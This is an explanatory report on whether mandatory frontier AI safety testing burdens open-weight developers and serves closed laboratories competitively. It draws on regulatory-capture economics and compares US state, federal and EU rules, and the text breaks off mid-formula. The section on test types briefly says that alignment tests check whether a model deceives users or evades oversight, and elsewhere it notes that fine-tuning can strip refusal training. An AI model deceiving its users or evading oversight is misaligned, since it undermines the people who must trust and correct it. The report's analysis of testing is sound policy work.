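# Do frontier AI safety testing requirements disadvantage open-weight developers, and is that a competitive strategy?

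## What is in dispute: open weights, safety tests and three separate claims

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Safety testing checks them for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Until recently, developers mostly chose for themselves whether to test, but governments have begun to organise testing. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of the most advanced US models' hacking abilities, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. One version of a Massachusetts bill went further and required independent testing every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

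These plans have started a dispute about competition. Some developers sell access to a model that stays on their own servers, while others publish the model itself for anyone to download. Critics of mandatory testing argue that it would most burden small firms and developers who publish their models, and that the big companies with closed models want it for that reason.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

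A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. But the finished weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

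The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file. Customers use the model through an app, or write software that sends requests through an API (a channel for one program to call another), and servers that the developer runs or licenses send back the answers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it a little further on their own data) without giving them the weights. The developer can still monitor traffic, block a user, add a filter, fix a flaw for every customer at once or switch the model off.

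An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers keep the training data and code private, so "open source" is usually the wrong name. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and no training code. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, is more open, with its weights, data and code all available under some limits on use.

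A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it and share it. The developer can publish a fixed version but cannot make people install it. Licence terms are weak protection too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control, but how much harm results is a question for experiments.

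DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and one of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* notes that few organisations can serve open models this large, so most people use them through an API. That API need not be the developer's, because Amazon, Microsoft or a specialist host such as Together AI can offer the same model. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer describe how competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A laboratory that makes its money by selling access to a closed model has an obvious reason to dislike this competition, especially when the open model is nearly as good. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites an Epoch AI estimate that in June 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

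### What a safety test examines, and who runs it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, said in a July 2026 Anthropic statement that he wants tests for "cyber, biological, and alignment risks before release". Pre-deployment testing covers roughly these risks.

In a cyber test, evaluators give the model some software or a simulated computer network and see whether it can find weaknesses and break in. In a biological test, they assess whether the model's help would bring a person without expert training closer to making a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out such help to novices. Both tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests examine whether it tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions. For these,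 evaluators set up situations in which the model could deceive its users or evade oversight and watch what happens.

The developer can run these tests itself, and usually does. It can also let in an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the model or audits the company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators in the company and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). A government can also do the testing. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

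An open model needs a different test from a closed one. A closed model's safety depends partly on safeguards such as filters and account bans, and an evaluator can reasonably count them. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without those safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. This means the developer must retrain its own model for harm, as an attacker would, and test the result. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

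Few others work to that standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation approaches the paper checked for, and most met none. This suggests that open developers have been testing too little, and that a law requiring proper tests would add work for most of them. But the extra work is not entirely specific to open models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so closed laboratories already submit to some testing of the bare model.

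### Who publishes open weights

RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) finds that, with rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China. Alibaba, a giant of online retail and cloud computing, publishes the Qwen series, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, are specialist laboratories. China's lead complicates any national testing rule, because a US statute cannot easily reach a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective.

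Large US firms release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google releases the weights of its Gemma models but not Gemini. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight release since 2019. Nvidia releases the weights of its Nemotron models, and has little to lose by doing so because it sells the chips that other companies' models run on. Meta did more than any other US company to make open weights respectable, but in April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark.

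Other developers are start-ups, including Mistral in France and Thinking Machines in the United States, whose Inkling is one of RedMonk's rare exceptions. The rest are non-profit and university groups. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, publishes Tulu 3, which it built by further training Meta's Llama. Tulu 3 is therefore a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying another developer's released weights. Research groups also use open models, and this role matters at least as much as developing them. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), a study of how well models handle planning questions, tested 22 open-weight models, 17 of them Chinese, and only three closed ones. One reason was that a company can change a closed model without notice, which prevents anyone from reliably repeating the experiment.

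Whether a developer publishes its weights is separate from how large it is, though the public argument often treats "open" and "small" as one property. Every combination exists. Alibaba is large and publishes its weights. Thinking Machines also publishes its weights and is small, at least next to Alibaba. Anthropic, which in August 2026 was heading for annual revenue of $65 billion, keeps its weights closed. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is closed and small.

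This matters when writing exemptions. An exemption for companies below a certain revenue helps Midjourney but not Alibaba, while an exemption for open weights helps Alibaba but not Midjourney.

### The quarrel of 2026

The immediate cause of the dispute was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to US frontier performance in July 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them within days, but Anthropic did not sign.

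David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, is the bluntest critic of mandatory testing. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". Sacks claims that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily obey, and so gets rid of start-ups and open models. The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and Sacks predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" while China carries on without them. By his account, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter, is milder. It accepts that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" but asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions",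 arguing that openness lets many more people find and fix flaws.

Amodei answers that he has never asked for a ban and that harmless open models are "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks that whether an open model is more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". On regulatory capture, he says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors. Masnick (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose headline continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

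### Three claims that travel together

Sacks's charge sounds like a single accusation, but it contains three claims.

1. **Unequal burden.** Testing rules cost open-weight developers, or small developers, more than others relative to their size or way of working.
2. **Excess over risk.** The inequality is greater than any difference in risk would justify.
3. **Commercial motive.** Closed laboratories seek such rules in order to gain an advantage over their rivals.

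Unequal burden is a claim about costs, regardless of intent. Testing rules can create it in two ways. The first is through company size. If a set of tests costs $1 million, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $10 million, but less than 0.002% for a company on course for $65 billion. A cost like this, which does not grow with the firm's output, is a fixed compliance cost. The second is through openness, which can add costs for rich and poor companies alike. For example, developers may have to do additional testing of modified versions or monitor users they cannot see. The relevant evidence is the text of the rules, the price of tests and the experience of other regulated industries.

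Some rules can burden closed developers more, so the claim can be true of one rule and false of another. The voluntary federal review in the United States covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), and includes a 30-day period before release in which even the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. The exemption for open models may not last, since officials told companies in August that they were considering including them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The White House has also kept the text secret and largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which Stan (2026) considers a handicap in itself in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

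A testing rule that costs some developers more than others may still be a good rule. Kahn compares it to food safety law, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to obey than family businesses do, but which still leaves the public better off. Evidence that the developers who pay more pose no more danger, or not enough to justify the difference, would count against a testing rule. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Experiments can estimate it, though not easily, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about how much competition to give up for a given amount of safety.

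An excessive rule also does not prove that a rival wanted it, because lawmakers can produce one by accident. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when an account is set up. The requirement made sense for Apple and Microsoft but very little sense for volunteer-run versions of the free Linux system, some of which have no central accounts. Slater attributes the mismatch to a habit of assuming that one company controls a product from end to end. Legislators revised the text after open-source developers explained the problem.

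A company can also lobby for a rule out of pure self-interest and the rule can still be justified. Closed laboratories plainly stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, but cost data and laboratory experiments cannot show whether they are seeking that gain. Better evidence includes which bills a company backed, which amendments it asked for, and above all whether it supported duties that would cost it more than its competitors. Amodei's reply about smaller competitors is evidence of this kind and deserves some weight, but it covers only small firms. An exemption for start-ups gives no relief to Alibaba or Nvidia, and the open models that threaten the price of closed ones are the strongest, whoever makes them.

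## Economic theory: when a costly rule helps the firms that must obey it

A company can gain by asking a government to regulate its own industry, even if complying is expensive, but only if the rule costs its competitors more or pushes some of them out of the market. Economists have worked out since the 1960s when this happens, and the conditions they identified can be checked against a testing rule for AI.

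### Coal wages and rivals' costs

The idea grew out of United Mine Workers v. Pennington, an American coal industry case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1965. Large coal companies were alleged to have agreed with the miners' union to impose higher wages and welfare payments on the whole industry, including small mines that could not afford them. Such an agreement was puzzling because the large companies had to pay the higher wages too.

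Williamson (1968), in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, found that a wage rise added more to the costs of small coal mines, which relied on labour, than to those of large mines, which relied on machinery. If wages are 60% of a small mine's costs and 30% of a large one's, for example, a 20% wage rise increases the small mine's costs by 12% and the large mine's by 6%. The large mine is worse off than before, but its competitors are worse off still, and the price of coal goes up.

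*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) turned this into a general theory, in which a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. Antitrust lawyers at the time worried mostly about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one fails and then raises its prices. That is risky because the large firm sells more, so it loses money faster than its victim and may never recover its losses. Raising rivals' costs avoids these problems. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output immediately, which lets the large firm charge more or sell more at once, even if the competitor stays in business.

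Salop and Scheffman list several ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs, including advertising races and exclusive contracts with suppliers. Regulation is one of the cheapest. They note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while being "virtually costless to the predator".

### The condition, with numbers

Their model has one large firm and a "fringe" of small ones. Each small firm is too small to affect the price, so it sells until making one more unit would cost more than the price. The large firm sets its price knowing that it will serve whatever demand the small firms leave over.

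Salop and Scheffman (1986) prove in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that a costly rule increases a large firm's profit if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

For example, in an imaginary market, buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P, and the small firms together supply P − 20. That leaves 120 − 2P units for the large firm, which can produce each one for 10. Its profit is (P − 10) × (120 − 2P), which is highest at a price of 35. At that price, it sells 50 units and makes 25 on each, for a profit of 1,250.

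Suppose a rule adds 10 to the small firms' cost per unit and nothing to the large firm's. The small firms then supply only P − 30, which leaves 130 − 2P for the large firm. Its most profitable price is now 37.5, at which it sells 55 units and earns 1,512.5. If the rule instead adds 10 to everyone's unit cost, the large firm charges 42.5, sells 45 units and earns only 1,012.5, so it would support the first rule and oppose the second.

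When the small firms' unit costs rise by 10, the large firm can sell its original 50 units at 40 instead of 35, so it gains as long as its own unit cost rises by less than 5. The price rises by only half of the small firms' extra cost because buyers purchase less as it rises. If buyers took the same quantity at any price, the price would rise by the full 10, and the large firm would gain even if its extra cost were almost as high as the small firms'.

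| Rule | Price | Large firm's sales | Large firm's profit | Small firms' sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 1,250 | 15 |
| Adds 10 to small firms' unit cost | 37.5 | 55 | 1,512.5 | 7.5 |
| Adds 10 to small firms' unit cost, 5 to the large firm's | 40 | 50 | 1,250 | 10 |
| Adds 10 to everyone's unit cost | 42.5 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 12.5 |
| Fixed bill that drives out all small firms | 55 | 45 | 2,025 minus the bill | 0 |

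Buyers lose in all of these cases, but a costly rule does not always hurt them. Salop and Scheffman show that the price can fall if the rule makes the small firms expand much more readily when prices rise, because the large firm then has less room to charge more. Total welfare can also rise if production moves from high-cost producers to a lower-cost one.

### When the cost is a fixed bill

A safety test, unlike a miner's wage, is a fixed cost. Once a firm has paid for the test, serving one more customer costs no more than before, so the firm has no reason to change its price. But a fixed cost can change the number of firms in the market.

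Suppose that the small firms in the example are ten identical businesses. Without a rule, each sells 1.5 units and makes a profit of 11.25. If every firm has to pay a test bill of 5, none leaves and the large firm's profit falls by 5. If the bill is 22, five small firms leave. The price rises to about 42, which is enough for the other five to stay, and the large firm earns about 1,480 after paying its own bill. If the bill is 50, all ten leave, because even a sole remaining small firm would make only about 49 before paying it. The large firm then charges 55, sells 45 units and earns 2,025 before the bill, or 1,975 after it.

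Once the bill is high enough to drive out all its tiny rivals, the large firm gains as long as its own bill is below 775, the difference between 2,025 and 1,250. It can pay as much as each rival, or many times more, and still gain.

The economist William Rogerson made an early version of this argument in 1984. According to *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015), he showed that an established firm that moves first can profitably keep newcomers out by increasing fixed costs. The paper extends the result to markets where several equal firms compete. Suppose three firms each earn 225 before fixed costs. With a fourth firm in the market, each would earn 144, and with only two, each would earn 400. The fourth firm has stayed out, so fixed costs must be at least 144 per firm, which leaves each of the three with at most 81. If a rule then raises fixed costs to 225, one firm leaves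 and the two survivors keep 175 each, more than double what they had.

This works because, in most standard models of competition, a firm gains more from a competitor's exit when there are fewer competitors to begin with. The firm that pushes for the rule can even be somewhat less efficient than the one that exits, but it must be confident that another firm will exit instead of it.

Hviid and Olczak point out that compliance costs are typically fixed, and they warn regulators about firms "appearing to argue against their own narrow best interests". A closed laboratory's support for duties that cost it more than its competitors is therefore a weaker test of its motives. Such support is usually evidence of good faith when the cost grows with sales, but when the cost is fixed and some competitors cannot pay it, the laboratory may gain more than it spends.

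### How a firm gets the rule it wants

Because governments write the laws, the theory must also explain why they would help companies. The classic explanation is George Stigler's 1971 theory of economic regulation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites it for the claim that an industry may capture regulation, so that rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they govern.

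When a whole industry captures its regulator, one would expect weak rules and friendly inspectors, but when one part of the industry captures the regulator at the expense of another, the rules may be strict because strict rules hurt the competitors. Sacks accuses Anthropic of this second kind of capture, so showing that a proposal is strict does not rebut the accusation.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected businesses to fight costly rules. He found that some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition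 one day a week.

Yandle also argued that regulators want to avoid mistakes and limit enforcement costs, so they tend to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone alike, which he says have "a false ring of fairness". One standard test for every developer is such a rule. It is easy to administer, and because its cost is fixed, it is hardest on the smallest firms.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", yet it has lasted. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another former government economist, concludes that the pattern is universal, although the moral arguments that win vary greatly between administrations.

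In the case of AI, the Baptists are the researchers and members of the public who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the closed laboratories. The fit is imperfect because Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, while an AI laboratory can employ people who sincerely fear the technology and also stand to make money from the rules they ask for. Both motives probably influence what the laboratory does.

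The theory also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. Sunday closing may well reduce drunkenness, whoever else benefits.

### A free download and the bill for testing it

Closed developers can recover the cost of a test from their customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how a company that keeps its weights private charges customers for fine-tuning, usually according to how much data they use, and again each time they use the resulting model. A $1 million test bill spread over millions of such payments adds little to each.

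A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from the downloads to cover the cost of safety testing. It may still earn money by hosting the model itself or by selling support and custom versions to businesses. An open model can also promote other products, such as Nvidia's chips or Alibaba's cloud services. For companies like these, testing is one more expense of promoting a product, and they will keep publishing weights as long as the promotion is worth more than it costs. A university group or a non-profit such as AI2 has no such product, so it has to pay for testing from a research budget or ask a donor.

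A firm's size therefore matters less than whether it sells something that becomes more valuable when its model spreads. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, would hardly notice a compliance cost that could stop a well-funded start-up from publishing its weights.

Hosting companies also make money from an open model, and thousands of businesses build on it, so they could in principle share the cost of testing. But once somebody has paid for the test, every host can offer the model, so each would prefer to let another pay. This is the usual problem with public goods, and it suggests that a fairly cheap remedy would be for the government or an industry fund to pay for testing open models.

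A closed laboratory gains from a testing requirement on open-weight models only if the publisher cancels the release, delays it or puts out a weaker model to avoid the test. The price increase in the worked example does not carry over to open weights, because competition among hosts keeps the price near the cost of computing, and a test paid for by the publisher does not change that cost. If the publisher still releases the same model on schedule, closed laboratories face the same cheap competition as before.

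By contrast, if every company hosting an open model had to check its users and keep records of what they did, each request would cost more to serve. Hosts can add capacity at a fairly constant cost, and Scheffman and Higgins explain in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that the price in such a market rises by the full amount of the rivals' extra cost. A closed laboratory that already had these systems and could run them for less would gain on every sale. Anyone worried about anticompetitive rules therefore has at least as much reason to examine recurring duties on hosts as the test before release.

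### A model of rules about openness

Some laws treat open models more leniently than closed ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is about how open a model must be to qualify for such treatment.

Their model has two players. The "generalist" has trained a general-purpose model, and the "specialist" wants to adapt it to a particular field. The regulator first announces an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for any model below it. The two players then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how open to make its model, from almost fully closed (near 0) to fully public (1). Last, the specialist decides how much to invest in improving the model.

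Opening the model makes it cheaper for the specialist to adapt, but the specialist then has to pay for more of the computing. The generalist saves that computing cost and gains some reputation, but loses revenue from selling access and has to prepare and document the release. If we hold the quality of the finished product fixed, the generalist stays closed whenever the penalty is smaller than

threshold × (revenue given up + cost of preparing the release − value of reputation − computing cost saved).

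If the threshold is demanding and the penalty is small, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, and the rule makes both players poorer without opening anything. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the rule can drive the generalist out of the market. If the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can make both players better off. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 lead the generalist to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed. The specialist then raises the product's quality from 0.10 to 0.27. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. If the original model is strong, the generalist has more revenue to lose, and the rule can at best move money from it to the specialist.

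This rule penalizes closed models, which is nearly the reverse of what open developers fear. But Qiu and colleagues count safety risk management as part of the cost of preparing an open release, and mandatory tests for open models would increase that cost. Under their formula, the penalty on closed models would then have to be larger to persuade the same developer to release its model openly. A government that exempts open models from paperwork but raises their testing costs is both encouraging and discouraging open release.

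A developer that stops publishing weights soon after a testing law takes effect may have been about to stop anyway. In the economic model, the generalist tends to close its AI model as performance improves, even without regulation, because customers will pay more for a better model. Meta's move to a closed model in 2026 fits this pattern.

The model does not address whether closed laboratories use testing rules against competitors. It has only one generalist, so there is no rival whose costs could rise, and it leaves out the risk that somebody misuses a powerful AI model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest that later work study competition between a closed incumbent and several other developers.

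### Reasons to doubt that it pays

Closed laboratories would also have to pay for tests, and in the worked example a cost of 10 per unit for every firm left the large firm 237.5 worse off. This is a good objection to the claim that incumbents always welcome regulation, but how far it applies to testing depends on the kind of cost. For a laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the cost of testing is negligible, but the cost of a delay is not. If a new model has to wait a month for approval, the developer loses a month of any extra income the model would have brought in, and the company with the most customers loses the most. A rule with cheap tests and long waits for approval could therefore hurt Anthropic far more than AI2.

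However, a closed laboratory may find it easier to limit its compliance costs. Burnat and Davidson model a company that sells an AI system and controls much of the evidence about how it behaves. In their model, the company meets the visible requirement but does nothing more to make its system easy to audit. When outside checking is weak, it also does less to prevent harm than is best for society. Anyone can run an open-weight model and look for failures, so its publisher has less control over the evidence. A rule that looks strict may therefore cost a closed laboratory less than its text suggests, unless independent evaluators get proper access.

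The rule may also burden the leader most. Many proposals apply only to developers above a coverage threshold, which is a set level of computing power, revenue or capability. If only the large firm in the example is above the threshold, and the rule adds 5 to its unit cost, its profit falls from 1,250 to 1,012.5 and the small firms sell more. Amodei says he wants this kind of rule. No version of the theory explains why a covered firm would seek it for profit, unless the firm expected another leading laboratory to suffer more.

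A threshold set at a fixed level of capability applies to the closed leaders first and to the strongest open models a few months later. By then the closed laboratories have built their testing teams. Only a threshold that rises with the frontier would keep exempting the developers behind it, and a government worried about how dangerous a model is in absolute terms has little reason to choose one.

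Economists also disagree about how often firms succeed in raising rivals' costs. Coate and Kleit accept the theory as valid but call its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the facts did not meet the theory's requirements. Judge Frank Easterbrook, a prominent antitrust scholar, recommended leaving the subject to academics for the foreseeable future.

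Scheffman became cautious about the theory, which he had begun working on as a government economist during an investigation of the major US oil companies. The companies were accused of bidding up the price of crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. Their internal documents were full of concern about the independents and hints about how to shut them out. But there was not much of a squeeze. Sales figures showed that the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them surplus petrol.

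Looking back after two decades, Scheffman and Higgins warn that false alarms are the great weakness of the theory of raising rivals' costs, because ordinary competition also harms rivals, who then complain. They found little convincing evidence that private firms had often raised rivals' costs in ways that damaged competition, except when firms used the government to exclude competitors or raise their costs. Closed AI laboratories are accused of doing exactly this, so general scepticism about the theory is a weaker defence for them. The exception is still only a reason to investigate, because many accusations of this kind could be false even if most real cases involve the government.

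### What would have to be observable

A claim that closed laboratories gain from a particular testing rule makes several predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. The rule raises costs for the competitors that hold prices down, which means the strongest open models and the companies that host them. If the cost is a fixed bill, some publishers cancel, delay or weaken a release because of it. Hardship among developers whose models nobody would have bought access to is a real burden, but it does not make a closed laboratory richer.
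2. Those competitors cannot easily escape. An exemption, a release just below the threshold or a donor who pays for the test would each spoil the strategy. So would a Chinese laboratory that ignores the rule, if US customers can still use its weights. In that case the rule could ruin US open developers and leave closed laboratories facing the same price competition.
3. Customers have few alternatives. Closed models' prices then rise, or fall more slowly than they would have without the rule. The second is hard to detect in a market where prices are dropping anyway.
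4. The extra profit is larger than everything the rule costs the closed laboratory, including delays to its own models.

Showing that a laboratory sought the advantage also requires evidence that it had some influence over the rule and used it to keep the parts that hurt competitors. Its position on public funding for tests is an unusually clear indication of its motive. A laboratory that wants dangerous models tested loses nothing if the government pays for small and open developers' tests, and it may get more testing as a result. But one that wants to raise its rivals' costs should oppose the subsidy, or at least find reasons to leave it out.

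## What the rules require and whom they cover

The US state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish how they handle the worst risks, but let them choose their own tests. None requires a model to pass a safety test before release. The European Union does require testing, and three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government stop a release. So in the United States, the criticism that testing rules favour closed laboratories applies mostly to bills that have not passed.

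*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, including the state and European rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early federal draft, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals of late 2026. Most of the thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US threshold is 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

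| Rule | Status | Coverage | What it requires | Who tests | Can government block a release? | Exemption for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model | Developer | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Developer | No | None |
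| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 | As in California | As in California, plus independent audits | Developer, with outside auditors | No | None reported |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | General-purpose models; testing duties from 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Model evaluation, including adversarial tests | Developer; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | From some documentation, never from testing |
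| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Frontier developers; the July version had compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Yes | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, introduced December 2026 | Advanced models | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Yes | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | None reported |

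### Publishing a plan and checking it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework. The framework covers how dangerous a model would have to be before the company acted, what the company would then do, how it protects the weights from theft, and who makes the decisions. Developers must review it at least once a year. With each new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the risk assessments, and any outside involvement in those assessments. New York and Illinois have much the same requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

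These laws concern only catastrophes. CSIS found that the US definitions require more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They cover causes such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. The EU also covers wider harms, such as large-scale manipulation.

SB 53 does not count information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a limited version of marginal risk, because a developer can defend a release by citing a textbook that contains the same recipe, but not by citing a competitor's open model that already gives the same answer.

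A developer could largely comply with SB 53 by running weak tests and describing them truthfully. Legislators have tried to close this gap by requiring outside review, but have mostly backed down. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but this met fierce opposition and was dropped before signing. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its requirement for outside review, but an auditor can do much of the job by comparing a company's records with its promises, so a model can be audited without anyone outside the company testing it.

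Very little of what the rules require is harder for an open-weight developer. A framework, a report and an audit take about the same work whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them private.

The laws in California and New York also place no duties on hosting companies, so they do not raise the cost of running open models. CSIS contrasts them with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have covered companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

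### Bills that would block a release

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have required each large developer to hire a licensed outside organisation within a year, and every six months after that, to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The draft would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about developing AI models.

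In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size and national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

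By early December, there were also two stricter proposals. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a covered developer might have to follow federal rules and several sets of state rules at once, which is another fixed cost.

The revised FRONTIER Act takes the lightest of the three approaches, relying on independent organisations and setting no binding federal safety standards. But a developer might find it hard to know in advance what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could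 stop a release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

Two of these provisions would heavily burden closed laboratories, and neither looks designed to hurt open competitors. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a new model internally, as well as before release, and the leading laboratories rely on their newest models for their own research. A limit on growth would hold back whoever was in front and, unless it also applied to the followers, give them time to catch up. Many of those followers publish their weights.

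Approval before release is more worrying for open-weight developers. A regulator can have a closed model switched off after approving it, but it can't recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A careful official would probably want more evidence before approving open weights, so a law that treats both kinds of model identically could still produce longer waits for open ones.

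Hashim and colleagues report no exemption for open weights in any of the three proposals. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors don't mention one either in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Definitions often determine whether a rule covers open weights. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines deploying a system as providing access to it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Under that wording, any duty that applies to deployment also applies to publishing weights. SB 53 has the same effect because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment.

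None of this is law yet. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

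### Which open-weight developers the thresholds catch

A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters used per token × tokens read,

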